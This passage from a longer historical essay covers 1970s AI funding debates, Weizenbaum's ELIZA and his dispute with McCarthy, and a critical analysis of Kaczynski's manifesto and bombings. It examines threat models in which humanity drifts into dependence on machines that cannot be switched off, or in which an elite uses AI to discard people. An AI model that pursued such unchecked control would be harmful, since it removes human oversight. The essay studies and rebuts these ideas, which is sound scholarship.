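The threat to funding came from James Lighthill, the Cambridge mathematician whose report helped bring on the first AI winter in Britain. Lighthill submitted the report in 1972, and the Science Research Council, which funded much British research, published it in 1973. He wanted to move money from "building robots" to industrial and biomedical uses, and he was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie saw this coming, and in February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". He also tried to put Lighthill in touch with American researchers who might change his mind. Meanwhile, the plan for the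 conference changed from a list of threats to a rough balance of threats and benefits. The benefits included computer aids for artists and a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to science.

This evidence makes it plausible that Lighthill affected Michie's agenda. Powell says only that he might have, and she quotes no letter in which Michie explains the new title. The evidence does much less to explain why the group chose to wait. Lighthill complained that the research was not useful enough. That complaint gives a researcher a good reason to talk about benefits but no obvious reason to play down dangers, since only a powerful technology is very dangerous. Most of the men who signed the conclusion also did not depend on British grants, and Balfour, who had no research to protect, shared the doubt that the time was right.

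The charge of insincerity is harder still to prove, because people can honestly list the risks of a technology and still think there is nothing useful to do about them yet. Powell argues that men who spent five days speculating cannot really have thought it "too early to speculate". That phrase is also slightly weak evidence. Powell takes it from a book by Margaret Boden, who gave it as McCarthy's reason for refusing to come, but Powell herself shows that he came.

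Her other explanation, faith in the research, has better support, at least for McCarthy, who expressed that faith himself. It also made his position inconsistent, because he held that it was too early to predict what harm AI would do but predicted that AI would make people wiser about policy.

Michie's actions suggest that he did not want to bury the subject. After the conference he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for it. He then tried to bring the group together again at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or people. He invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, which partly addressed Olson's complaint about the first meeting. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad, and sometime before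 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course that would have covered it. The men who had agreed that more time was needed showed little interest in continuing the discussion.

### What Weizenbaum learned from ELIZA

Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923 and fled to the United States with his Jewish family in the 1930s. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that carried on a typed conversation. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a tool for studying how people interpret and misinterpret one another, and never meant to invent what people now call a chatbot.

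In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. The role suited the program because a therapist can keep a conversation going with questions and needs to know very little about the world. ELIZA searched a person's typed message for keywords and answered with a question prepared for the keyword it found. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask them to talk about their family. Sometimes it turned the person's own words into a question or asked them to say more.

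The University of St Andrews lecture notes *Joseph Weizenbaum* list the reactions to ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum. People wanted to be alone with the program, some believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, and therapists suggested automating therapy. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's booklet *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence*, probably nobody took ELIZA for an intelligent being, but many users felt that it understood them. The therapists' suggestion made Weizenbaum angry. He was not immune to ELIZA's effect himself; Sarasin (2022) notes that he called the program "her".

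ELIZA is a problem for the plan to wait until machines are more capable. The group at the villa had tied the need for action to the machines' intelligence, but ELIZA had none, and respectable people were already proposing to give it a job that requires understanding. If people hand over decisions because a machine *seems* to understand, harm can begin long before the machine is capable.

### Deciding and choosing

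In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to McCarthy's review, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that his book set no limit on how intelligent a computer might in principle become. Critics often took him to be saying that computers could never be very intelligent. He argued that a computer would acquire its knowledge through experiences quite unlike a human being's, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human matters.

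Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. The Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his book of the same name, explains that deciding is a kind of calculation, which people can eventually program, while choosing depends on judgment, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Samuel's checkers program, for example, decided on each move and even on how much weight to give each feature of the board, but Samuel had chosen that it should try to win.

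The distinction between deciding and choosing is useful but hard to apply. Suppose a hospital has one bed and two patients, and a program assigns the bed to the patient more likely to survive. The program has decided, but the choice was made by whoever picked the rule. A doctor who follows the same rule hasn't chosen either, so we can't use the distinction to settle whether the program or the doctor should follow it. It is still a reason to find out who picked the rule and whether anyone still feels responsible for it. One of Weizenbaum's main worries was that nobody would, because programs were becoming so complicated that nobody understood the basis for their decisions, and managers and doctors could then act as if they weren't responsible for the results.

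Weizenbaum had two reasons for keeping machines away from certain tasks. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes the first: "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", so people should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. This is hard to dispute, but it would stop applying if someone built a wise computer. The second reason, which sets him apart from McCarthy, is that computers ought not to do certain things even if they can.

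Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. In his reply to McCarthy, he said that treatment by a machine would encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he could not see how it could "cure" anyone in the full sense. He compared this to surgeons, who have to distance themselves from a patient to cut, and who may end up seeing everybody as an object, including themselves. But he accepted that surgeons should go on operating, as long as they remember somewhere in their minds that the patient is a whole person. The comparison therefore supports caution about machine therapy rather than a ban. He also offered no evidence that it would affect patients as he feared. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, supporters of today's self-help apps argue that waiting lists for human therapists are long and that an app is better than nothing. Weizenbaum's argument is strongest when a patient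 could have seen a person instead.

### The replies

McCarthy thought Weizenbaum's book was hostile to science and owed something to the politics of the "new left", the student and anti-war movements of the 1960s. Weizenbaum compared this to calling people "pinko". In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) offered to drop the sentence about the new left unless he could put it more clearly. He explained that he had really wanted to defend the Defense Department, which paid for much of the research. Weizenbaum had predicted that large organisations, including the government, would use speech recognition for snooping.

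McCarthy also argued that a difference in experience would not stop computers from understanding people. He pointed to people who are deaf and blind, who miss much of what others experience and still develop a surprisingly similar view of the world. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks understanding requires the full range of human experience. But people who are deaf and blind have bodies, families and childhoods, and nobody in 1976 knew how to give a computer the equivalent.

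McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer on computer psychotherapy than they sounded. McCarthy knew of no program he would recommend to patients, and thought work on one was premature until researchers understood the mind better. But he rejected Weizenbaum's description of such work as "obscene", and asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. He saw nothing immoral in trying to build a program if it passed the usual medical tests for effectiveness and side effects.

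McCarthy was most afraid of what other people would do with the book. He believed there was a movement to give outsiders "power of approval over scientific work", and that Weizenbaum was helping it. This fear may also explain why waiting appealed to him, since someone who expects regulators to be worse than what they regulate will want to put them off for as long as possible.

Benjamin Kuipers, of MIT's AI laboratory, tried to restate the good points of Weizenbaum's book without its heated tone. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) agreed that there would be an "enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. A computer would therefore be unsuitable as a judge or a psychiatrist, since both jobs require sharing a good deal of culture with the people they deal with. But he called this a technical judgment, not a moral one. Engineers might one day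 narrow the gulf, which would weaken Kuipers's objection but not Weizenbaum's. Kuipers also insisted that a human must be responsible for anything a machine does, at least until somebody knows what it would mean for a machine to take responsibility.

Michie reviewed the book too. In a passage that Powell quotes, he wrote that scientists who believe, as he did, that reason and technology are on balance forces for good would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy". That describes their reaction but doesn't answer the book's argument, since someone can think that technology is good on balance and still not want a computer to sentence a criminal.

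The best criticism came from Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford. His *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) reduced the book to an argument with two premises: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems because they have to ignore whatever people can't express in a language. Weizenbaum concluded that it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs.

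Buchanan doubted that the premise about whole persons was as simple as it looked. People sometimes want to be treated anonymously, as when they vote. Taken to an extreme, the argument would also mean that the worst human decision-maker is better than the best program. He thought programs are dangerous mainly when used by managers who do not understand them. A competent manager knows the basis for a program's decisions and is willing to overrule them. A program is also safer if people can question it about its assumptions and reasoning.

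This answer is practical and close to Wiener's advice, which Buchanan quoted with approval, to leave to people what belongs to people and to computers what belongs to computers. But it relies on competent managers who have time to ask questions. Weizenbaum complained that managers were giving up that responsibility, and Buchanan admitted that some already had.

Weizenbaum never published an answer to this review. In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) said he did not find the review offensive and so did not feel "compelled by anger" to reply. He thought it was deep enough to deserve a careful response, but said he would probably not have time to write one. He did not withdraw his angry reply to McCarthy, and the dispute remained unresolved. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) said he had already commented on these views at "more than sufficient length".

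### What the two sides shared

The records of the villa suggest that Weizenbaum was less alone than people have often thought. Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, sums up the usual picture of him as a "Jeremiah howling in the wilderness". Powell points out that Weizenbaum and the group at the villa all worried about programs that nobody could understand, side effects, and what machines would do to people's opinion of themselves. The group also feared that machine intelligence would help governments watch their citizens, which was close to Weizenbaum's fear about speech recognition. Michie had put Weizenbaum's article on the reading list. In it, Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on computers and society ends by trusting the computer scientist to protect everyone, which is more or less how the meeting ended.

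McCarthy and Weizenbaum mostly agreed about the dangers but disagreed about whether better machines would help. McCarthy saw every improvement in AI as a reason to expect wiser decisions. Weizenbaum thought improvements would make people more willing to give up decisions they ought to make themselves. By 1983 he was expressing this more bitterly. In The New York Review of Books, he reviewed a book about Japan's plans for intelligent computers and called the computer "a solution looking for problems". He feared that people would make a "Faustian bargain", giving up the right and the responsibility to determine their own values in exchange for convenience and entertainment.

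Oddly, the men who wanted to wait had thought more about government action than Weizenbaum, who did not want to wait. At the villa they had at least discussed state control of access to databases. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to give up some kinds of research, including projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee, but he relied on each scientist to listen to an "inner voice" and have the courage to refuse. Buchanan objected that almost any research worth doing has side effects that nobody can foresee. He added that we may not feel any safer knowing that someone has consulted his conscience, since we do not know what it tells him.

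## Kaczynski's argument for destroying industrial technology

Weizenbaum hoped that individual scientists would refuse to do certain kinds of research. Ted Kaczynski thought that no refusal, law or code of ethics could work for long, and that people would have to destroy modern technology as a whole. He had been an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. He got The Washington Post to print his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), by threatening to kill again. He worked alone but used the name "FC" and wrote as "we".

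The manifesto is mainly about freedom. Of its 232 numbered paragraphs, about 45 attack "leftism", which Kaczynski regarded as a false rebellion that distracts people from technology. Only eight, numbers 171 to 178, discuss futures with and without intelligent machines. He would have wanted to destroy industrial society even if someone had proved that machines could never think.

### The argument in five steps

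1. People need goals that take real effort to reach. They need to pursue these goals under their own direction, alone or in a small group, and to succeed fairly often.
2. Industrial society denies this to most people. It meets their physical needs in return for obedience, while large organisations make the decisions on which their lives depend.
3. Reform cannot restore what people have lost, because the parts of modern technology depend on one another and its growth wears down any limits placed on it.
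4. If the system survives, it will turn people into engineered products. If it breaks down, the disaster will be worse the bigger the system has grown.
5. People should therefore bring down the whole system, in every country, and sooner rather than later.

Kaczynski called the need in the first step the "power process". He thought that a man who could have anything by wishing for it would enjoy himself for a while and then become bored and depressed, because people need to struggle for things as well as to have them. He divided drives into those that take hardly any effort to satisfy, those that take serious effort, and those that people can't satisfy however hard they try. He thought that only the second kind serves the power process, and that industrial society had left people with few real ones. Getting food now takes little more than turning up for work and doing as one is told. People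 can't keep themselves safe from a nuclear accident, because their safety depends on strangers at the power station.

Kaczynski thought people fill the gap with "surrogate activities", in which they pursue goals they set themselves just to have something to work towards. His test was whether a person who had to spend most of his energy on staying alive, in ways that exercised his mind and body, would feel seriously deprived without the goal. If not, the activity is a surrogate. By this test Emperor Hirohito's marine biology was a surrogate activity, and so is most science, art and sport. The test proves less than Kaczynski thought. Someone who had never learned to read might not miss novels, but that doesn't mean people who love novels are making do with a substitute.

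Kaczynski defined freedom in terms of the power process. A free person controls the "life-and-death issues of one's existence", such as food, shelter and defence, without supervision from anyone, especially a large organisation. Constitutional rights matter much less under this definition. A person is unfree if an organisation has power over him, however gently it uses that power. Kaczynski said he would oppose industrial society even if most of its members were well satisfied.

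Some of his arguments against reform are quite good. Advanced medicine needs chemistry, computer science and a rich economy to pay for it, so people cannot keep it and give up the rest of industrial technology. Each invention also looks desirable by itself. He wrote that nobody had a good reason to resist the telephone, yet all these advances together gave remote officials and technicians control over people's lives. An invention that is optional at first may also change society until people have to use it. At first cars took nothing from anyone who preferred to walk, but then cities spread out to suit drivers, and most people could no longer walk to work or to the shops.

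Kaczynski compared technology and freedom to a strong neighbour and a weak one. The strong neighbour keeps demanding some of the weak one's land and settling for half of what he asked, until he has all of it. Kaczynski also thought that technologies outlast the laws that restrict them. If a country banned the genetic engineering of human beings, the technique would still be available when the ban broke down.

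### The passage on intelligent machines

Kaczynski first supposed that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Vast systems of machines would then do all the work. Either the machines would make their own decisions or people would keep control of them.

Kaczynski thought nobody could guess how machines would behave if they made all the decisions. He expected people to drift into dependence on machines, rather than hand over power deliberately or have machines seize it. People would let machines decide more and more because the machines decided better, while society grew too complicated for people to run. By then, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

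Kaczynski thought that if people kept control of the machines, only a tiny elite would have it, and that elite would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until the others died out. A soft-hearted elite might look after the others, giving each person a wholesome hobby and "treatment" to anyone dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought people living this way might be happy but would have become domestic animals.

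He also considered what would happen if nobody managed to develop AI. Machines would still take over the simpler jobs, so more and more people would be unable to find work. Those who had jobs would need ever more training and have to be more reliable and docile. Or machines might do everything important while people earned a living by shining each other's shoes and waiting on each other's tables, which he thought a contemptible end for the human race.

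Drifting into dependence is close to what Wiener feared. Wiener had said that letting machines outdo people would be suicide, and Kaczynski added that by then trying to stop would be suicide too. But the machine in Wiener's war game did harm because people had given it the wrong purpose and could not correct it in time. Kaczynski's machines need not make any mistakes, since people defer to them because their decisions are better. Following Wiener's advice to state the purpose more carefully would therefore only speed up the drift.

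Kaczynski's argument has the same gap as Butler's, because people who cannot do without machines may still be able to replace the ones that work badly. They lose control only if they cannot tell which machines those are, or if every replacement has the same fault. Wiener's point that machines can act faster than people can understand them is a reason to expect this loss of control.

The future in which an elite controls the machines raises the separate question of whether people have power only because somebody needs their work. Workers can strike, but people without jobs can still vote, and their votes count equally. Kaczynski thought one vote among a million was worth almost nothing. A better reason for his pessimism would be that governments have so far needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse to act against a majority, and machines that replaced them might not refuse.

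### Where the ideas came from

UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) described a 2021 study by the political theorist Sean Fleming as the first extensive study of Kaczynski's ideology. The study traced his ideas mainly to the French philosopher and sociologist Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. For *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024), Fleming used archival copies of the journals, drafts and notes that the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin. According to Fleming, Kaczynski took the ideas of the power process and surrogate activities from Morris and Seligman, and his criticism of technology mainly from Ellul.

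Ellul set out his theory in a 1954 book, published in English as *The Technological Society*. He used the word "technique" for machines and any other method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, such as advertising, accounting or propaganda. If a farmer finds a cheaper way to grow wheat, for example, his neighbours have to copy him or sell up. The bigger harvest then needs better transport and storage, which need managers with methods of their own. Nobody plans the result, and at each stage there seems to be only one sensible choice. Ellul called technique autonomous because he thought it developed according to what was efficient and what earlier methods had made possible, while morality and politics adapted to it afterwards.

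Ellul's theory is about people, who stop asking what a method is for once they know it works better than the old one. He did not mean that machines have wishes. The theory explains a good deal, but efficiency determines less than he supposed, because people first have to decide what they want to do efficiently. For example, France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while neighboring Germany, which is just as industrial, closed its last reactors in 2023.

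Kaczynski wrote to Ellul, but Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) points out that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, honoured him for helping to save French Jews. He also belonged to the left that Kaczynski despised, and counted Marx among his main influences. In a foreword for American readers, Ellul denied being a fatalist and said his forecast would prove wrong if enough people understood what technique was doing to them and decided to assert their freedom. He later wrote a book telling Christians to reject violence. Kaczynski accepted Ellul's diagnosis but abandoned his hope that people might change course once they understood it.

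Kaczynski would have wanted to destroy the industrial system even if its environmental problems were solved, and he admitted in the manifesto that a rational plan might one day solve them. People often call him an environmentalist, and he did offer "wild nature" as his ideal. Fleming found that he meant it sincerely but used it differently from most radical environmentalists, who tend to see nature as a balance among living things. Kaczynski saw a violent struggle for survival in which people could be free. He had been sending bombs for nearly a decade when he first heard of Earth First!, the best-known radical environmental group of the time, in about 1987. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, reads the manifesto as an attempt to rouse environmental extremists. That may be right about whom Kaczynski hoped to persuade, but his own reasons did not come from environmentalism.

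### The later argument from competition

In prison Kaczynski wrote a longer defence of his views, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2016). Its second chapter is about "self-propagating systems", which tend to promote their own survival and either grow or produce others like themselves. Examples include wolf packs, nations, corporations and churches. These systems can do this without their members intending it, as a beehive does.

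His main example is a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. The kingdoms that clear the most land can grow more food, support more people and raise bigger armies. A kingdom that saves its trees for the future is weaker now, so its neighbours conquer it. Soon only reckless kingdoms are left, and when the forest is gone they all collapse. Kaczynski concluded that in the short term natural selection favours systems that pursue their own advantage with little regard for the consequences. Fast transport and communication now allow such systems to operate worldwide, so he expected a few of them to hold most of the power. He thought this would remain true even if machines replaced humans.

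A system that supports people who contribute nothing uses up resources that its rivals can spend on growing. Once machines did all the useful work, competition would favour systems that discarded people, whether or not anyone in charge was cruel. The manifesto had left the fate of useless people to the character of the elite, but on this argument a soft-hearted elite would lose to a ruthless one.

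Kaczynski's argument that competition rewards recklessness resembles both Vinge's reason for doubting that laws could stop AI and Critch and Russell's story about automated companies. Kaczynski admitted that he was going "out on a limb" and could not prove his propositions. Competition doesn't always reward recklessness, because a larger body can punish it, as a national government does when it stops its towns from raiding one another. The kingdoms in his example could agree to protect the forest and join forces against any king who cheated. No government rules the whole world, so countries would have to rely on treaties, which are harder to enforce, but restraint would still be possible.

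The argument also counts against Kaczynski's own plan. A country that gave up modern technology would be weaker than rivals that kept it, just as a kingdom that spares its forests is weaker than rivals that clear theirs for farmland.

### Counting only the harms

The most careful criticism of Kaczynski's whole argument is *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019), by the philosopher Ole Martin Moen. He objects that Kaczynski considers only technology's harms. Average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks to advances such as fertilisers, clean water, vaccines and antibiotics. Kaczynski mentioned longer lives in his first paragraph but gave them almost no weight afterwards.

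Moen thinks this follows from an ethical assumption that Kaczynski never defended. Kaczynski conceded that people in pre-industrial societies were powerless against disease, but said they could accept it "stoically" because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people today could not be stoical about bureaucrats. If a child is dying of a fever, it is little comfort that no organisation is to blame. Kaczynski did not think early societies were idyllic, and mentioned that some of them abused women. But he offered no good evidence that their members were more contented than modern people. He also attributed the rise in depression to the loss of the power process without ruling out other causes.

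Moen also says that on Kaczynski's terms industrial society "simply cannot win". Kaczynski notes in the manifesto that no law stops people from going to live in the wild. Moen says he dismissed this freedom because he thought an opportunity loses its value when society provides it. This is slightly unfair, because the two remarks come from different passages. His actual, and reasonable, objection to living in the wild was that very little wild country is left. But Moen is right about the general pattern. Kaczynski did say people would still be "on a leash" if society gave them opportunities for the power process, so no improvement society made could have satisfied him.

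### The deaths

Kaczynski acknowledged that many people would die if the system broke down suddenly, because the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology. In a 2009 letter, which Fleming quotes, he said he would prefer a world with a thousandth of its population at the time, or about 7 million people.

One of Kaczynski's three defences in the manifesto was that a collapse would be worse the longer it was delayed, so revolutionaries might reduce the number of deaths by hastening it. This argument depends on how likely a later collapse is. If, hypothetically, a collapse now would kill 3 billion people and one in fifty years would kill 6 billion, causing one now would lead to fewer deaths on average only if the chance of the later collapse were more than one half. Kaczynski did not estimate this chance, and he said that the system might survive. He claimed that a revolution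 could succeed only if the system was already in serious trouble, but societies in serious trouble often recover.

Another defence was that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life. People may reasonably risk their own lives for freedom, but most of those who died would not have agreed to the risk, and many would be children. Kaczynski defined freedom as control over the life-and-death issues of one's own existence. A small group that caused a famine would violate this principle by deciding those issues for billions of strangers.

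His last defence was that nobody can be sure industrial society will cause less suffering than its collapse would. This may be true, but doubt about the future is a poor reason to choose a course that is certain to kill a great many people.

### From hard to impossible

The argument against reform begins with five principles of history. The first is that small changes to a long-term trend do not last. Kaczynski's example was a campaign against corruption, which has little effect once the reformers relax. He called the principle "almost a tautology", because a trend that small changes could divert would not count as a long-term trend. But if the principle is true by definition, it cannot show that the growth of technology is a trend of this kind. He also described all five principles as rules of thumb that have exceptions, so they can show that reform is hard but not that it is impossible.

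Kaczynski mentioned ozone depletion as a danger with unknown results, but it turned out to be a good counterexample to his argument. It showed that people can sometimes remove a harmful part of technology without giving up the rest. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, many of which were used in refrigerators. Manufacturers switched to other gases, so people could keep using refrigerators.

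Kaczynski could reply that this reform suited the system, since nobody profits from a damaged planet, but that freedom does not suit it. Shorter working hours are a better test of his claim that reform always fails. Many factory owners opposed them, but laws and trade unions cut working hours anyway, and the change has lasted for generations. Kaczynski would probably have said that people fill the extra time with surrogate activities. If so, his claim depends on not counting reforms that succeeded.

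### The odds of a revolution

Kaczynski argued that under some conditions revolution is easier than reform, because people will make great sacrifices for a new world but not for a regulation. He had in mind the French and Russian revolutions, which he thought had failed to build the societies they promised but had destroyed the old ones. Neither destroyed technology, though, and the Russian revolutionaries went on to build factories as fast as they could.

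He also answered the objection that technology never goes backwards. After the fall of Rome, a village smith could still make steel, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair because they needed a large organisation to maintain them. Most modern technology also depends on large organisations, and he thought that if people lost it for a generation or so, they would need centuries to rebuild it. His argument makes it plausible that a collapse would last, but it doesn't show that anyone could cause one.

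The revolution would also have to be worldwide, and Kaczynski admitted that nobody could guarantee this. He hoped that countries would come to depend so much on trade with each other that a collapse in one would spread to the rest. But he warned that many survivors would want to get the factories running again. To stop them, Moen argues, the revolutionaries would have to burn the advanced libraries, destroy every computer that held scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or kill people with a scientific education. They would need a large organisation with power over everyone, which is what Kaczynski wanted to abolish.

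Moen doubts that Kaczynski expected to succeed. He suggests that Kaczynski thought of industrial society as something like a concentration camp, from which people should try to escape however poor their chances. This reading fits the manifesto fairly well. It would also explain how Kaczynski, after killing three people, could end the manifesto by admitting that some of his statements "may be flatly false".

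Some anarchists who shared Kaczynski's dislike of industry also rejected his plan. Fleming reports that the editors of the magazine *Green Anarchist* called his theory of revolution "unpleasantly elitist". Fulano (1996) argued in *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* that people should carefully withdraw from the industrial society they had built, and preserve what was perishing rather than destroy what exists.

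### What is left without the violence

Moen accepts two of Kaczynski's worries. The first is that people cannot foresee what a technology will lead to, as nobody could have known that the printing press would set off the Reformation. The second is that even if people could foresee the danger, they would find it hard to hold back a dangerous technology, because anyone who holds back gives an advantage to those who do not. Kaczynski's point about cars is also sound, since a choice that is free for the first person who makes it may not be free for the last. His account of people drifting into dependence on machines is sound too, if it is combined with Wiener's reason for thinking that people could not correct the machines.

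None of this depends on his theory of the power process or his preference for pre-industrial life, and Butler, Wiener and Ellul had already said most of it. It also does not support revolution. If people cannot predict the effects of a new technology, they are even less able to predict the effects of destroying all technology. If competition is the problem, the obvious remedy is an agreement among the competitors.

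Moen notes that Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favour using technology to improve human beings, share some of Kaczynski's worries. They recommend research on the most serious risks, stronger institutions and more cooperation between countries. Savulescu also defends more surveillance, and would like to use biology to make people more cooperative if that is possible. Kaczynski would have taken this as proof that he was right, since he had predicted that society would, with good intentions, re-engineer people to fit its technology.

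## The Unabomber attacks and how the public received the manifesto

Between May 1978 and April 1995, Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people. Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento, California, died in December 1985. Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, died at his home in New Jersey in December 1994, and Gilbert Murray, a timber industry lobbyist, died in Sacramento in April 1995. Newspapers at the time reported 23 injured, while the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) counts 24. The FBI named the case UNABOM because the early targets were universities and airlines, and reporters called the unknown bomber the Unabomber.

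At least six of the 16 bombs hit people or places connected with computing. In 1982 one arrived for the head of the computer science department at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. His secretary, Janet Smith, opened it and suffered burns and shrapnel wounds to her face, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*. Two bombs in a Berkeley building used by computer scientists badly injured Diogenes Angelakos, a professor, in 1982 and John Hauser, a graduate student, in 1985. Scrutton died later that year, and in 1987 a bomb injured Gary Wright outside a computer store in Salt Lake City. Kaczynski then stopped for six years. In June 1993 he injured Charles Epstein, a geneticist in California, and two days later David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, who lost the use of his right hand and suffered damage to his right eye.

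### The targets and the ideas

Kaczynski explained his attacks in a letter to The New York Times in April 1995. According to NCJRS, a US government library of research on crime, he wrote that he was attacking "specialists in technical fields" and hoped to destroy the worldwide industrial system. The attacks on computer scientists and a geneticist fit that description. Mosser was not a technician, but Kaczynski said he killed him because Mosser's firm made a business of manipulating people's attitudes. That reason also fits, since Ellul had counted advertising and propaganda as techniques.

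Kaczynski's ideas explain the kinds of people he targeted better than they explain the individual victims. In the manifesto, printed by The Washington Post (1995), he tells revolutionaries to set the public against a "power-holding elite" of politicians, scientists, senior executives and officials. His victims included a secretary and a shopkeeper, who did not belong to that elite. Murray died because he opened a parcel addressed to his predecessor. The FBI says that Kaczynski picked his victims at random from library research. This is compatible with the letter, since he could have used his theory to choose a type of person and then found a name in a reference book.

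His theory also gave him little reason to attack individuals. If technology grows by its own logic, whatever anyone intends, someone else will take over the work of any computer scientist he kills. He gave a better explanation in the manifesto, where he wrote that without violence nobody would have published his essay or remembered it, though attacking almost anyone would have served that purpose.

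Fleming argues that Kaczynski's psychology may help explain why he became violent, but only his ideology can explain why he attacked scientists and executives rather than officials or people he had quarrelled with. Prosecutors later quoted a 1971 journal entry in which Kaczynski said his motive was "simply personal revenge". Fleming points out that in the same entry Kaczynski said he wanted revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment", so the motive was political as well as personal.

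Fleming therefore classes him as an anti-tech terrorist, not an environmental one. The label matters because there are so few other fatal attacks. The political scientist Michael Loadenthal studied 11,562 illegal incidents linked to the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010 and found only four fatal attacks, three of them by Kaczynski. Without those three, that record contains almost no evidence that environmentalists kill people.

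### The bargain over publication

In late June 1995 Kaczynski sent the manifesto to The New York Times, The Washington Post and the magazine Penthouse. He offered to stop trying to kill people if one of the newspapers printed it in full within three months and then printed three yearly follow-ups, but he reserved the right to destroy property. If both newspapers refused, Penthouse could print it, but he would kill one more person first.

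The two newspapers printed excerpts of about 3,000 words on 2 August. Only the Post printed the full text, as an eight-page supplement on 19 September. The Times could add a separate section only on Sundays, according to its front-page report that morning, *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (McFadden, 1995). The Independent's *I'm a serial bomber, published, you know* reported that neither publisher wanted to give the bomber the larger Sunday readership. The two papers shared the cost of $30,000 to $40,000.

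Later accounts often get the details of publication wrong. Barnett says both newspapers printed the 3,000-word excerpts on 19 September, and the ABA Journal's *April 3, 1996* says both published the manifesto. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, writing only three weeks after the event, dated publication to mid-August. The newspapers' own reports agree with each other and with Hernandez's trade press article, *Entire Unabomber Manifesto Published by New York Times, Washington Post*.

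The publishers, Donald Graham of the Post and Arthur Sulzberger Jr. of the Times, met Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh on 13 September before deciding to print the manifesto. Reno and Freeh recommended printing it "for public safety reasons". Graham said neither newspaper had any journalistic reason to do so. Sulzberger told Howard Kurtz of the Post that if the killing stopped, it was a good deal, and if it continued, the newspapers had lost only the cost of newsprint.

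That calculation left out the risk of imitators, which Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who studied terrorism, had raised in August when Hernandez interviewed him about the excerpts. Post also thought Kaczynski's promise to stop was worthless, because Kaczynski had said he might resume if the FBI kept looking for him, as it obviously would. Sulzberger replied to the worry about imitators that no one else had a 17-year record of violence. That record was a good reason to take Kaczynski's threat more seriously than an ordinary crank's, but a would-be imitator could also learn from Sulzberger's reply that a record of violence gets an essay printed.

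The FBI also wanted to find a reader who recognised the author. Edwin Diamond, who taught journalism at New York University, was sceptical. He told Hernandez that the bomber was probably the only person in America reading the manifesto, and that the police would catch him doing so.

### The arrest

The manifesto led to the bomber's arrest because his younger brother, David Kaczynski, recognised Ted's language and arguments in it. After months of anguish, David, a social worker in New York State, went to the authorities and gave them letters and other papers that Ted had written. FBI analysts compared these with the manifesto and concluded that the same man had almost certainly written both, which helped the FBI get a search warrant. Agents arrested Ted Kaczynski at his cabin near Lincoln, Montana, on 3 April 1996.

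Publication of the manifesto led to Kaczynski's identification after 17 years of detective work had failed to identify him. In September 1995 the FBI was looking for a man in his early forties, probably in Northern California, who had studied something like the history of science in Chicago in the late 1970s. Kaczynski was 53, lived in Montana and had left academic life in 1969.

It is much less clear that printing the manifesto would have stopped the bombs. Kaczynski sent none between September and April, but agents found one in his cabin ready for mailing. That bomb does not prove that he meant to break his promise, because he had reserved the right to attack property, but it suggests that he had not given up bombing.

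### What readers made of it

The FBI had asked Kirkpatrick Sale to review the manuscript before it appeared. Sale was a leading "neo-Luddite", part of a loose group of technology critics named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. His article reached newsstands just as the Post printed the full text, and The Nation later reprinted part of it in a piece titled *April 3, 1996* (Sale, 2015). Sale agreed that reform could not change the direction of a society and that revolution might be necessary, but he could not work out what kind of revolution Kaczynski wanted. Kaczynski allowed in two footnotes that it might be only a change of attitudes, followed by a gradual and painless decline of industry. Sale found this peculiar because Kaczynski had been killing people and elsewhere took the French and Russian revolutions as his models.

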